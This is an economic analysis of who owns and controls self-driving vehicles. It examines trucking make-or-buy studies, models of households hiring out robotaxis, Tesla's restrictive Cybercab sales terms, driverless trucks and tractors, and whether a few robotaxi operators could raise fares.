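The theory may also fit small owners better than robotaxi companies. Hart and Holmstrom (2002), in *Theory of firm scope*, acknowledge that it seems to describe owner-managed firms better than large companies, whose chief executives often own little of the business. It is more useful for deciding whether a family or local investor should control a car than for explaining a contract between Waymo and Uber.

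### Monitoring and coordination pull in opposite directions

*Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (2003), Baker and Hubbard's companion study, examines whether a company that ships goods should use its own trucks or hire an outside carrier. They compared segments again, this time with surveys from 1987, 1992 and 1997. Shippers' own fleets made up 50.1 percent of tractors in 1987, 54.6 percent in 1992 and 51.7 percent in 1997.

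Shippers used their own trucks more when they could monitor drivers better. In segments where trip recorder use rose by 20 percentage points more than elsewhere, the share of shippers' own trucks rose by about 2 points more. The effect was clearest for packaged food and mixed cargo, which drivers often help unload. A driver who takes too long to unload may speed to make up the time. Trip recorders show how long drivers spend driving and unloading, so shippers could trust their own drivers with both. Baker and Hubbard found no effect for raw materials and bulky goods, which drivers seldom unload.

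Better coordination favored outside carriers. When 20 percent of a segment's trucks had the more expensive computers instead of trip recorders, outside carriers' share was about 3 percentage points higher. Dispatchers who know where every truck is can find better return loads, and outside carriers have more customers to draw on. Baker and Hubbard's check for other causes supported the general pattern but couldn't precisely separate the effects of monitoring and coordination.

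In their model, effort e spent looking for loads costs e²/2. Let g be the value of each unit of effort spent finding a return load, and h the value of each unit spent finding a rival customer as leverage. When drivers only drive, an outside carrier puts effort g into return loads and wastes effort h/2 on leverage. A broker who finds return loads for a shipper's own fleet keeps only half the gain, so the broker's effort is g/2. The net values are

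outside carrier: g²/2 − h²/8
shipper's own fleet: 3g²/8.

The outside carrier does better by (g² − h²)/8, which is positive whenever g is larger than h. Better coordination raises g and so increases this advantage.

A driverless truck has no driver whose driving and unloading need monitoring. That leaves only coordination, which in this model favors outside carriers. The same reasoning would favor a ride service that serves a whole city over a company that keeps its own robotaxis for its staff.

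Baker and Hubbard describe the effect of coordination as "smaller, less integrated firms," because shippers that hire a carrier no longer own trucks. Truck ownership could become more or less concentrated as a result. If 100 factories with ten trucks each handed their hauling to four large carriers, ownership would be more concentrated, but it would be less concentrated if they hired 1,000 carriers with one truck each. The study didn't measure how many carriers took over the work.

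## Will households keep their own cars and hire them out?

Self-driving doesn't remove the main reasons households own a car, such as having it at the door at rush hour and leaving their belongings in it. For people who travel a lot, owning also costs much less per mile.

### The yearly bill

A new car costs its American owner $11,577 a year, or 77 cents a mile, according to *New Vehicle Costs Drop* (2025) from AAA, a motoring club. That assumes 15,000 miles a year. Roughly $8,000 of the annual cost is depreciation, insurance, loan interest and registration, which owners mostly pay however little they drive. The rest, about 24 cents a mile, is fuel, maintenance and tires. The fixed part may be higher for self-driving cars, since most of them are electric. NerdWallet's *What Is the Total Cost of Owning a Car?* reports that registration and taxes in AAA's 2026 study average $1,051 a year for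 a medium electric sedan and $609 for a gasoline one.

Waymo doesn't publish a price per mile, but $5 is a reasonable guess. The price-comparison app Obi put Waymo's average San Francisco fare at about $20 in the spring of 2025, and Waymo's California rides average about four miles, though long trips cost less per mile than short ones. Hall reports that Waymo's rides cost 31 to 41 percent more than Uber's or Lyft's.

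If a robotaxi charges f dollars a mile, riding is cheaper than owning for anyone who travels fewer than 8,000 / (f − 0.24) miles a year.

| Fare per mile | 15,000 miles by robotaxi | Riding is cheaper below |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $75,000 | 1,700 miles a year |
| $3.00 | $45,000 | 2,900 |
| $1.50 | $22,500 | 6,300 |
| $1.00 | $15,000 | 10,500 |

At roughly Waymo's present fares, only people who travel less than five miles a day save money by giving up a new car. Most households drive older cars that cost less to own, so every figure in the last column would be lower for them. Fares would have to fall by more than two thirds to raise the threshold to the often-quoted 6,000 miles or so a year. A household with two cars might give up the one it drives less well before fares fell that far.

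### Hiring out the spare hours

Private sharing would instead cut the cost of owning a self-driving car, by letting a dispatch platform hire it out when the owner doesn't need it. A household that has already bought a Cybercab for its own use has to cover only the extra costs of hiring it out. If those are $2 a ride, a 20 percent commission and $6,000 a year for commercial insurance, as in the earlier cost estimates, the household breaks even on far fewer rides a day than someone who buys the same car only to hire it out.

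| Fare per ride | Household that already has the car | Buyer who only hires it out |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | 2.2 rides a day | 5.6 |
| $9 | 3.2 | 8.2 |
| $6 | 5.9 | 15.3 |

Family cars may therefore be the cheapest robotaxis available. If each gave five rides a day, about 10,000 of them would provide as many rides as Waymo did in California in September 2026. That is fewer than one in a thousand of the state's cars.

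Households have not yet hired out their own self-driving cars at scale. In 2016 Musk proposed that Tesla owners add their cars to a shared fleet through an app and put the income toward their loan or lease payments, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克画饼成真！特斯拉车主可坐享其成* (2026). In November 2026 an Uber driver in Austin told Musk it would be better to send out a Model Y than to spend time driving it. Musk answered that a trial might start in December, but didn't say where, who could join or how Tesla would split the fares. In *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*, Mehrotra (2026) had reported a later target, the second quarter of 2027, also without terms for earnings or insurance.

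Tesla currently forbids people who buy a Cybercab for personal use from hiring it out without Tesla's permission. Musk said in early December that Tesla hadn't finished the software that keeps an individual's Cybercab from getting stuck where nobody can rescue it, according to Levin in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*. Musk expects Tesla to own the vast majority of Cybercabs, according to Hogan in *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*.

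### Who would own, who would list and who would ride

Until a trial runs, the evidence on private sharing comes from models. Many of them assume a fixed set of car owners. Wang, Lin and Li (2021), in *Aggregate Modeling and Equilibrium Analysis of the Crowdsourcing Market for Autonomous Vehicles*, let owners decide whether to rent out a self-driving car but not whether to buy one. They found that a platform might lose money while few cars take part. Li and Zardini model both decisions, which matters because income from hiring out could persuade some people to buy a car, while easy access to shared cars could persuade others to sell theirs. Guo, Li and Zeng (2019), in *Platform Competition in the Sharing Economy*, studied new-car registrations in China as Didi and Uber spread. They point out that these human-driven services also gave passengers an alternative to owning a car and would-be drivers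 a reason to buy one.

People in Li and Zardini's model differ only in how much of the day they need a vehicle. Each person chooses whether to own a car. Owners then choose how much of the car's idle time to list on the platform. Everyone else requests rides, or travels another way if no car is nearby.

In the baseline, a car costs $31.72 a day (AAA's yearly figure divided by 365) plus a premium for the self-driving equipment. Riders pay $18.75 for each hour aboard, or $6.25 for the standard 20-minute trip. The platform keeps a quarter of the fare, and each hour the car drives for others costs its owner $6.

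Riders get the nearest idle car within two kilometers, and waiting costs them $30 an hour. When owners list more cars, the nearest one is closer on average, so pickups take less time and living without a car becomes easier.

Owners who list their car may find it busy when they want it back. An owner will accept a five-minute delay, so a recall succeeds if the car is idle or within five minutes of dropping off its passenger. The probability of success is

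1 − s·u·(1 − h/m + t),

where s is the share of the day the owner lists the car and u is the share of listed time with a passenger aboard. The delay the owner accepts is h, the length of a trip is m, and t is the pickup time as a fraction of the trip. Take an owner who travels 59 minutes in a 12-hour day and lists the car for the rest, so s is 0.92. If the car carries passengers 40 percent of that time and pickups take two minutes, the result is 1 − 0.92 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.25 + 0.1) = 0.69. Nearly one recall in three fails.

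Li and Zardini assume that failing to get the car back when needed hurts heavy users more, and they show that each owner then offers either all of the car's spare time for hire or none of it. With two-minute pickups and the baseline figures, only owners who use their car for less than about an hour and a half a day hire it out.

These choices affect one another. If more owners list their cars, some people sell theirs and become riders. Their trips keep the listed cars busier, which raises the income from each car and encourages others to buy one, but also makes it harder for owners to get their cars back when they want them. Li and Zardini look for outcomes in which nobody wants to change their choice. There is always one such outcome with no market, because nobody lists a car when there are no riders and nobody can ride when no cars are listed.

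Some people in the model become investment owners, who buy a car mainly to hire it out. With a $10 premium, a car costs $41.72 a day and its owner clears about $8.06 for each hour with a passenger, ignoring pickups. An investment owner therefore needs at least 5.2 hours with passengers a day, or about 16 rides, to break even.

### Fewer cars, and more than half of them for hire

One of Li and Zardini's cases has a 12-hour day, a $10 premium and 20 potential participants per square kilometer. They call that density of participants medium, though San Francisco has nearly 7,000 residents per square kilometer.

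| Share of people | Without private sharing | With private sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Own a car for their own travel | 34.40% | 10.44% |
| Own a car to hire it out | 0% | 12.44% |
| Own no car | 65.60% | 77.12% |
| Total ownership | 34.40% | 22.88% |

Total ownership falls by a third, even though one person in eight has bought a car to hire out. Those cars allow the other owners to give theirs up.

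Solving the model's equations shows who these people are. Without the platform, people buy a car if they travel more than about 67 minutes a day. With it, only those who travel more than about 110 minutes keep a car for themselves, and they don't list it. The investment owners travel less than about 19 minutes a day, and everyone in between rides in shared cars. So in this case every shared car belongs to someone who hardly needs one, and no household hires out the car it depends on. An investor's car carries passengers for nearly six hours a day, on about 17 rides, and earns an owner who never uses it roughly $2.50 a day after costs.

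Whether a market forms depends on how widely people's travel is spread over the day. Li and Zardini model this by confining all travel and sharing to a window of 24, 12, eight or four hours. They found that no market forms when everyone travels within the same four hours, because owners' cars have too little spare time to list. With eight hours, a market forms only where many people take part and the premium is low. With 12 or 24 hours, one forms under a wide range of conditions.

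Private sharing doesn't always reduce the number of cars. With a 24-hour window, ownership rises in dense markets where the self-driving premium is high, usually because more people buy cars to hire out than give up their own. In a dense market with a $30 premium and a 12-hour window, no service can start unless people can buy cars to hire out, rather than only list cars they would own anyway.

### The platform's choices

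A platform seeking revenue has little reason to reduce car ownership. Li and Zardini tried many combinations of fare and commission in the medium-density market, and the terms that brought in the most revenue never reduced ownership. With no premium, the platform could cut ownership by about 10 percentage points if it gave up about 11 percent of its maximum revenue. With a $30 premium, the highest-revenue terms raised ownership by about six points, and keeping it at its original level would cost the platform 41 percent of its revenue.

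Cheaper rides don't reliably reduce ownership either. In a sparse market, raising the fare from the lowest workable level draws more cars into service. The service can then handle nearly all of non-owners' travel, up from 11 percent, and ownership falls even though rides cost more.

The platform can also influence who supplies the cars if it can predict from owners' schedules when they will want them back. In the dense market with a $30 premium, investment owners supply every shared car if the platform predicts no recalls. As predictions improve, heavier users start to list their own cars, and no investment owners remain once the platform predicts about 46 percent of recalls. Ownership goes from 2.6 points lower than without sharing to about three points higher when the platform predicts every recall.

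### Rules that backfire

A city that wants fewer cars might limit how many hours a day an owner can list one, since that would affect investment owners most. Li and Zardini found that this can work only where family cars can replace the investors' cars that leave. In a medium-density market with a $4 premium, a mild limit reduces ownership slightly, but the strictest limit raises it by up to 14.3 points because riders lose the service and buy cars again. In the dense market with a $30 premium, cutting the listing day by about an hour and a half ends the service.

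Taxing each car reduces ownership but also shrinks the shared fleet. In the case where ownership fell from 34.40 to 22.88 percent, private sharing accounts for the whole 11.5-point drop with no tax. With a tax of $15 a day, sharing accounts for only about 4.4 points, and the tax accounts for the rest of the drop. Where the premium is $30, a much smaller tax closes the sharing market, at about $6 a day in the dense market and $3 in the medium one.

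Subsidizing riders has a different drawback, which is that some of the public money goes to people who buy cars to hire them out. In a dense market with no premium, a subsidy first lowers ownership by making rides cheaper. It also keeps the listed cars busier, and at some point it becomes worth buying one to hire out. Investment owners, about 16 percent of the population, then enter the market, and ownership jumps.

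### What the result depends on

Li and Zardini describe their numbers as illustrative, and several of their assumptions could change the outcome.

The model's standard trip covers about four miles for $6.25, roughly a third of what Waymo charged in 2025. In the model, an hour of travel is worth $37.50, while Waymo's fare for a trip of that length is around $60 an hour, so nobody would ride at today's prices. The results describe a later market with much cheaper rides.

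In the model's baseline, people get no value from traveling by bus, bicycle or any other alternative to a car. Even so, only about a third of people own a self-driving car before the platform arrives, whereas more than nine in ten American households have a vehicle now. The model is therefore better evidence about the direction of changes in ownership than about their size.

How much people would mind a failed recall largely decides whether families or investment owners supply the shared cars. Li and Zardini assume a value for this and test others, but nobody has measured it.

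Each person in the model owns at most one car, and no company runs a fleet. The people who hire out cars for a living barely use the cars themselves, so a company with 1,000 cars could fill the same role. The 12.44 percent could represent thousands of small investors or one leasing firm, because the model doesn't distinguish between them.

Li and Zardini assume that owners recall their cars at random times, regardless of the demand for rides. They acknowledge that this understates how hard it is to recall a car if owners want theirs at rush hour.

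*Sharing economy in the era of full automation* (Wang, Zhang and Ma, 2026) examines that last problem by following cars through the day in 15-minute steps. In a simple town with one residential and one commercial area, riders travel to work between 7 and 10 a.m. and return home between 5 and 8 p.m. A platform has 100 cars of its own and can rent private ones by the hour. Private car owners make the same commute, earlier or later than the riders.

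The service meets more demand as the gap between owners' and riders' commute times widens, with most of the improvement coming after the gap passes an hour. The service gets worse when owners insist on having their cars back well before they need them. If owners hold back four hours in total around their own trips and the gap is under an hour, the platform rents no private cars. Long distances between the two areas also make the service worse, because the cars have to go home empty. If the drive between the areas takes an hour and commute times differ little, the platform again rents no private cars.

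Wang and colleagues are more optimistic that renting out private cars can be profitable. They derive a fare above which a platform gains from renting at least some of them. For a trip of 30 minutes each way, the platform may have to rent the car for up to three hours. If the most willing owners accept $1 an hour and running the car costs 60 cents per quarter hour, the platform gains at any fare above $5.40. Most ride-hailing trips in Chicago during a week in November 2024 passed a test of this kind. The test is easy to pass because it depends on the few owners who would accept $1 an hour, while others are assumed to want as much as $25.

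### Would platforms want private cars?

In these models the platform will use private cars whenever they are cheap enough. Siddiq and Taylor (2022), in *Ride-Hailing Platforms*, find that whether competing platforms would be better off with self-driving cars depends on the price of the cars and who owns them.

| Who owns the cars | Price of the cars | Platforms' profit | Riders and drivers combined | Society as a whole |
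|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Low | Falls | Gain | Gains |
| Individuals | High | Doesn't fall | Lose | Gains |
| Platforms | Low | Doesn't fall | Gain | Gains |
| Platforms | High | Falls | Lose | Loses |

A platform that buys cars commits its money before it knows the demand, so it cuts fares to fill the cars, and its rival does the same. UCLA Anderson Review's *Robotaxis Aren’t Sure Route to Ride-Hailing Profits* explains that if the cars are expensive, the platform can lose more in fares than it saves on drivers' pay. Using individually owned cars avoids this commitment, but when those cars are cheap, either platform can call up plenty of them at any time, which makes a price war easy to start.

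Whoever owns the cars, riders and drivers as a group gain only when the cars are cheap. Drivers lose pay in any case, and fares fall enough to make up for it only if the cars cost little.

Platforms have the least to gain from individually owned cars when ordinary people can best afford them, even though society gains from such cars at any price in the model. Platforms might then prefer to run their own fleets or sign up partners, which could concentrate ownership. Siddiq told UCLA that partnerships with carmakers are closer to the case where platforms own the cars, because the partners decide how many to deploy before they see the demand.

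Tesla, by contrast, could do well from private sharing even if fares were low, because it would earn money from each Cybercab it sold and from the software subscription. The price war in Siddiq and Taylor's model also requires rival platforms to have access to private cars. If Tesla allowed its customers to use only its own app, no other platform could use their cars.

### What would have to be true

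Fares would have to fall a long way before many households gave up their cars, and the people supplying the rides would have to cover their costs at those lower fares. At $1.50 a mile, a four-mile ride costs $6. At that price, a family that already has a Cybercab breaks even at about six rides a day, while someone who bought one to hire out needs 15.

Investment owners could supply a large share of rides only if their costs stayed close to those of big companies. The margin in the medium-density case is about $2.50 a day, so a company that saved $3 a day per car on insurance or repairs could stay in business on earnings that would drive a small investor out. Small investors would need depots, loans and insurance on nearly the same terms as a fleet, and a developer willing to sell them cars and let them take passengers.

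Families have a cost advantage over fleets because they have already paid for the car for other reasons. For hiring out to work, though, enough households would have to buy self-driving cars, at prices that include a software subscription, and trust the platform to return them on time. Enough of them would also have to travel at different hours from their customers. Tesla's trial, if it goes ahead, would provide the first real evidence on whether owners list their cars at rush hour or only when few people want a ride.

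## What do buyers of self-driving cars, trucks and tractors control?

Tesla owners need Tesla's permission to hire out their cars, and Cybercab buyers also need it for many other decisions that car owners normally make alone. Makers of self-driving trucks and tractors leave more decisions to the buyer, mainly because a person can still drive most of those machines.

### Tesla's promises since 2016

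Tesla's customers were originally supposed to supply most of its robotaxis. Musk (2016), in *Master Plan, Part Deux*, wrote that robotaxi income could sometimes exceed an owner's loan or lease payment, and that Tesla would run its own cars only in cities where customers didn't supply enough. Three months later, Tesla said on its website that buyers could share a self-driving Tesla with friends and family, but could earn money with it only on Tesla's own network, according to Reuters' *Tesla Plans To Roll Out Uber-Style Ride Service* (2016).

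In 2019 Musk said Tesla's robotaxi network would open the next year and that Tesla would take a 30 percent commission, as Apple sometimes does in its App Store. He predicted that each car would earn a gross profit of $30,000 a year. *3 Takeaways From Tesla's Autonomy Day Event* (Reisinger, 2019) explains that this was for the owner and Tesla together, which would leave the owner $21,000. The owner would get less if Tesla took its commission from fares instead of profit. If a car took in $50,000 and cost $20,000 to run, Tesla would take $15,000, leaving the owner $15,000.

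The network didn't open to customers' cars, but Musk kept promising it would. In 2024 he said owners could add their cars for a few hours or for weeks and keep most of the money, according to Notebookcheck. That year he also presented the Cybercab as a $30,000 car that could earn money while its owner slept, without mentioning a subscription, according to TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers* (2026). Lambert recounts that owners had meanwhile paid up to $15,000 for Tesla's driving software on the promise of taxi income.

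On September 3, 2026, the day paid Cybercab rides began in Austin, Tesla circulated a form for businesses that might buy Cybercabs, run them on its network and split the revenue. On November 13 it invited a few customers to buy one for personal use. *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) reports that Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of engineering, had told investors in October that the company would start small and learn about ownership and fleet management. Musk now expects Tesla to own the vast majority of Cybercabs, which reverses the company's 2016 plan.

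### What a Cybercab buyer gets

Axios obtained the first sales agreements, and Muller (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab*, describes the main restrictions:

- The owner must pay for a subscription, currently $299 a month.
- The car runs only in areas Tesla has approved, and Tesla can change them.
- The owner can't sell or transfer the car without Tesla's permission. The penalty is at least $50,000, and Tesla can disable the car remotely.
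- The owner generally can't lend the car without riding along, though Tesla can allow exceptions through its app.
- The owner can't use the car for paid rides or deliveries without Tesla's authorization.

Tesla's Cybercab subscription covers software, roadside assistance and routine maintenance, including tires. Owners pay for insurance, registration, parking, charging and cleaning, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts Cybercab Ownership Behind a $299 Monthly Subscription* (2026).

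Potter reports that in November the approved areas were parts of eight cities in Texas and Florida. The map for private owners may differ from the map for Tesla's robotaxis, so Tesla's own cars could serve streets that a customer's car can't enter.

The agreement divides the four parts of ownership like this:

| Part of ownership | Buyer | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Holds it | Must approve any sale or transfer |
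| Residual control | Chooses trips within the map | Sets the map, can change the rules and can disable the car |
| Residual income | None without permission for paid use; bears the car's loss of value | Collects the subscription and decides whether the car may earn anything |
| Liability | Must buy insurance | Unsettled |

Most of these powers are specific rights that the contract gives Tesla. Residual control, in Grossman and Hart's sense, covers only what the contract leaves open, such as whether to put a bumper sticker on the car. But Tesla can change the contract. TechSpot reports that it can raise the subscription price on 30 days' notice, and that owners who keep using the service after a rule change count as having agreed to it. Tesla can therefore settle a question the contract doesn't cover by adding a rule in its own favor, which is very close to holding residual control.

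An owner who rejects a new rule can cancel, but then the car can't go anywhere. This gives Tesla a strong bargaining position once it has sold the car. Let b be the monthly benefit a household gets from its Cybercab after paying for electricity and insurance, k the monthly cost of buying the car, and f the subscription fee. The household buys if

b > k + f,

but once it has bought the car, it keeps subscribing as long as

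b > f.

Suppose a self-driving car is worth $900 a month to a household, the car itself costs $500 a month and Tesla's fee is $299 a month. The household buys, because the total is $799. Once the household owns the car, Tesla could triple the fee to $897 and the household would still pay. The right to resell the car freely wouldn't help much, because any new owner would face the same fee and would offer less for the car.

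Tesla probably won't go that far, because it wants to sell more Cybercabs next year and a sudden increase would scare buyers away. Musk has suggested cutting the fee to about $115, but Tesla hadn't done so by November 23, when *Tesla's Cybercab Has A Very Steep Monthly Ownership Cost You Can't Avoid* (Greenbaum, 2026) put the compulsory fee at about $300.

The car's legal status is also uncertain. On September 3 the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an audit of how Tesla certified the Cybercab, which has no conventional steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit will consider how far Tesla relied on deciding that some safety standards don't apply to the car. Tesla had until October 30 to answer, and there was no further news by early December, according to IT之家's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026).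 The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said then that final rules for cars without manual controls would come soon. Until then, buyers risk owning a car that regulators decide Tesla shouldn't have certified.

### Which terms does safety explain?

Tesla has good reasons for some of these terms. Nobody aboard a Cybercab can drive it, so a car that strays outside the area its software can handle may leave its passengers stranded. The car needs software updates and remote staff for as long as it is on the road, and a monthly fee is a natural way to pay for them. American law requires manufacturers to fix safety defects for free for years after a sale. A company that may be held responsible for the car's driving will want to know who has it and whether they maintain it.

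The flat subscription explains the ban on paid rides better than safety does, since a car is no more dangerous because its passenger paid. Tesla pays for the tires and maintenance, so an owner who hires the car out earns money from every extra mile while Tesla pays for the wear. At 10 cents a mile for repairs and tires, a private car that travels 13,000 miles a year costs Tesla $1,300, while a busy robotaxi that travels 70,000 miles costs $7,000, nearly twice the $3,588 that Tesla collects in subscription fees. Baker and Hubbard saw a similar danger of overuse in trucking. But Tesla could solve the problem by charging commercial owners by the mile, so the flat subscription explains a temporary ban better than a permanent one.

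The resale rule is partly reasonable too. A buyer in Chicago couldn't use a Cybercab, and a new owner has to accept the subscription. But Tesla could enforce that just by refusing to activate the car, and the minimum penalty is two thirds more than the car's price.

Carmakers have restricted resale mainly to stop people from buying scarce vehicles and reselling them at a profit. Ford barred buyers of its GT sports car from selling within two years, according to TechRadar's *Buying a Cybertruck?*. In 2023 Tesla's agreement for the Cybertruck pickup restricted resale in the first year. BGR quotes the penalty as $50,000 or the sale price, whichever was greater. Tesla dropped the clause after press coverage, according to Edmunds' *Tesla Threatened to Sue Cybertruck Flippers for $50,000*. It later restored the clause and then removed it again, probably because the rush to resell had faded, according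 to InsideEVs.

Muller gives no end date for the Cybercab rule. If Tesla drops the rule once the cars are easy to get, it was probably aimed at resellers. If the rule stays, Tesla will control resales for the life of the car. Either way, a lender would want an exception, since a car is poor collateral if the lender needs Tesla's permission to sell it after repossession.

Critics doubt that Tesla will take on responsibility to match its control. CleanTechnica (2026) warns buyers that Tesla will use every legal means to deny liability if sued, and cites a Florida judge's sanctions order against the company. Buyers also face the risk that the manufacturer fails. When the electric-car company Fisker went bankrupt in 2024, owners could still drive their cars, but thousands had to organize to keep their software and parts supply going.

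### Other self-driving cars for private buyers

A steering wheel limits what a manufacturer can charge for its software. Tesla charges $99 a month for the driver-assistance software in models other than the Cybercab, and an owner who cancels can still drive the car. That owner will pay no more than the convenience of not driving is worth. The Cybercab has no steering wheel, so its owner might pay up to the full value of having the car.

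Most other companies that have announced self-driving cars for households plan to keep the steering wheel. General Motors said in 2025 that it would offer highway driving that does not require the driver's attention, starting in 2028 with a Cadillac SUV. Toyota and Waymo agreed that year to explore using Waymo's technology in privately owned cars. Mercedes-Benz has already sold a Level 3 system, which drives the car in limited conditions, as a yearly subscription. If the subscription lapses on a car with a steering wheel, the owner loses the self-driving feature but can still drive the car.

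Tensor, a smaller company, has come closest to Musk's original promise. In 2025 it announced a Level 4 car for private buyers, with a steering wheel that folds away. It also announced a partnership with Lyft that would let owners offer their cars on Lyft's app. If Tensor delivers, its customers could earn money through a company that didn't build their car. Tesla, by contrast, requires Cybercab owners to get permission before they use any other company's platform.

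### Driverless trucks by the mile

Trucking companies generally expect to own their driverless trucks and pay a developer to drive them. Aurora, which began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, started out by hauling freight itself. In the longer term, it plans for trucking companies to buy trucks with its driving system installed and pay a fee for each mile. Atlas Energy Solutions, which delivers sand to oil wells in West Texas, owns driverless trucks and pays another developer, Kodiak, for the system that drives them.

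The developer's fee could easily become the haulier's largest cost. Suppose the developer charges 70 cents a mile, which is a guess, and a truck covers 200,000 miles a year because it doesn't stop for a driver to rest. The haulier would pay the developer $140,000 a year for that truck, not much less than the price of a new one.

But a haulier can return to human drivers as long as the truck has a cab, which limits the developer's fee. A driver's wages and benefits cost American carriers about $1 a mile. A driverless truck also spreads its purchase price over more miles. At $170,000 and the 0.2 capital charge used for robotaxis, a truck costs $34,000 a year, which is 34 cents a mile over 100,000 miles with a driver and 17 cents a mile over 200,000 miles without one. The haulier would therefore pay the developer up to about $1.17 a mile, or less if the extra miles wear the truck out sooner.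 The limit weakens if developers remove the cab to save money, or if so many drivers leave the trade that hauliers can't hire them back.

Hauliers keep much more control than Cybercab buyers. The developer decides which roads its system can handle, but the haulier chooses the customers, sets the freight rates and keeps what is left after paying the developer's fee. It can also buy trucks with different driving systems, although a truck built for one system can't easily switch to another. More than nine in ten American trucking companies have ten trucks or fewer, and a per-mile fee would let them use the technology without paying to develop it. They could still use it only on roads that a developer has mapped, and developers will probably start with the routes and terminals of large carriers.

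### Tractors and the planting season

Farmers have another reason to own their machines, because neighbors growing the same crop need machines in the same weeks. Suppose a farm must plant 2,000 acres in the ten dry days of a typical spring. A tractor and planter cover 20 acres an hour, so a driver working 12 hours a day finishes in a little over eight days. The farm next door needs its own tractor, because if it waited for this one, it would have fewer than two dry days left to plant.

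A driverless tractor could work 22 hours a day and finish in under five days. Two farms could then share one tractor, but one of them would have to go second and risk rain. A company that hired out tractors would face a peak in demand, like a robotaxi fleet at rush hour, although its slack period would last for months.

Hiring machines works when the busy weeks differ from place to place. American harvesting crews start cutting wheat in Texas in late spring and follow the ripening crop north toward Canada, using the same combines for months. Driverless machines could make this easier because nobody would have to spend the summer away from home to drive the combines, though somebody would still have to haul them between farms.

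Self-driving may also make it easier for small farms to own machines. Tractors grew large partly because each needed a driver, and a bigger tractor spreads the driver's pay over more acres. If the machines drive themselves, a farm could use several small ones and add them one at a time.

In 2022, John Deere presented a driverless version of one of its large tractors, built for farmers to own. The farmer takes it to the field, starts it from a phone and leaves. It works on the farmer's own land, so the farmer decides where it runs. A person can still drive it.

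Even so, a tractor's owner can depend heavily on the manufacturer. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission and two states sued Deere, alleging that it provided complete repair software only to its dealers. Deere disputed the allegation. Control over repairs gives the manufacturer the most leverage at times like planting season, when a farmer with a broken tractor can't wait a week for a dealer.

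Remote locks can also protect the owner. In 2022 Russian troops took Deere machines from a dealership in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and hauled them to Chechnya, where a remote lock made them useless. Aircraft leasing companies had no such lock on the planes they lost in Russia that year.

| Machine | Who decides where it runs | Who keeps what it earns | If the developer withdraws the software |
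|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercab sold to a household | Tesla | Nobody, unless Tesla permits paid use | The car can't move |
| Ordinary Tesla | Owner | Owner | The owner drives |
| Driverless truck with a cab | Haulier, on roads the system can handle | Haulier, after the fee | The haulier hires a driver |
| Driverless tractor with a cab | Farmer | Farmer | The farmer drives |

### Many owners and one controller

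If 100,000 households each bought a Cybercab, the concentration index would be 0.1 measured by who holds title and 10,000 measured by who controls the cars. The low figure reflects how widely gains and losses in the cars' value would be spread. A price cut by Tesla would cost all 100,000 households money, just as Tesla's price cuts hurt the leasing company MisterGreen. But the households couldn't compete with one another for riders, since Tesla would decide whether their cars could carry passengers and on which app. For questions about competition and power, such a fleet counts as concentrated.

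Many owners can follow one company's rules without that company having a monopoly. Franchisees run about 95 percent of McDonald's restaurants, and the company controls the menu, the brand and who may buy a franchise. But franchisees set many of their own prices, keep the profit after paying the company, and can sell their kitchen equipment. Customers who dislike McDonald's can also go to another chain. A Cybercab owner can't set prices, keep the profit after paying Tesla, or sell the vehicle without Tesla's permission.

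Driverless trucking would be closer to the restaurant case. If thousands of hauliers used one developer's system, they would still compete on freight rates, but the developer could raise all their costs at once. The market for driving systems would be concentrated even though the market for freight was not. Competition from other developers, or a ready supply of human drivers, would limit how much the developer could raise those costs.

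Control may also eventually affect who legally owns the cars. If fleets can negotiate a fixed software price, a guaranteed service area and the right to resell, but households can't, the cars will be a safer investment for fleets, even at the same price.

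## Could a few operators raise fares?

Fleets that can negotiate better terms than households may end up with most of the robotaxis, which would leave two or three companies setting fares in each city. How far they could raise them depends on how many riders would leave. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage of its rides that a company loses when it raises fares by 1 percent. If each extra ride costs the company c and the elasticity is ε, its most profitable fare is

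p = c·ε / (ε − 1).

With a cost of $6, the company's most profitable fare is $9 if the elasticity is 3 and $18 if it is 1.5. If the elasticity is below 1, the company profits from raising the fare until riders become more sensitive to the price.

### What riders could do instead

For most Americans, the main alternative to a robotaxi is their own car. Once a household owns one, a four-mile trip costs about a dollar plus parking, compared with roughly $20 in a Waymo.

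A robotaxi company without close rivals could raise fares most in neighborhoods with poor transit and few cars, where Hall reports that demand for ride-hailing is highly inelastic. The evidence comes from taxes on ride-hailing, which passengers mostly paid. One study he cites found that minority neighborhoods bore more than their share of the tax because they tended to have fewer transit alternatives. Hall also cites an estimate that riders got $1.60 of benefit, beyond what they paid, for every dollar they spent on UberX, so many of them would have paid much more.

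Two robotaxi fleets in one city don't always compete for the same riders. *Competition among Ride Service Providers with Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) models companies that set a separate fare for each pair of origin and destination, and under some conditions the fare on a route is as high with two companies as with one. Chen and Geroliminis (2026), in *Strategic Dispatching Equilibrium under Competition in Multi-Regional Ride-Hailing Markets*, simulated two companies in a city with two districts. The smaller company tended to keep its cars in one district until its share of all cars passed a threshold, so riders in the other district had only one service. Evenly matched fleets served more riders and earned a higher combined profit than unequal ones.

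Switching apps is easy, as Hall says, but a rival's fare matters only to riders who look at it, and most don't. NBER's *Do Rideshare Users Comparison Shop?* (2026) summarizes a study by Fossett, Luca and Xu, who compared Uber and Lyft quotes for 2,238 identical trips in New York. The quotes differed by $3.50 on average, or 14 percent of the fare, and neither app was consistently cheaper. Yet of the people who opened one app on a given day, only 16 percent opened the other. If checking takes a minute and riders value their time at $28.80 an hour, they should compare 97 percent of the time.

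Waymo's new subscription gives its most frequent riders even less reason to compare other services. In June, Waymo began inviting riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix to join a $29.99 monthly plan with priority matching, free cancellations and 10 percent back in credits (Popa 2026, *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*). The credits cover the fee once a member spends $300 a month.

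Human drivers are the broadest limit on robotaxi fares, but robotaxis affect how many drivers there are and what they need to charge.

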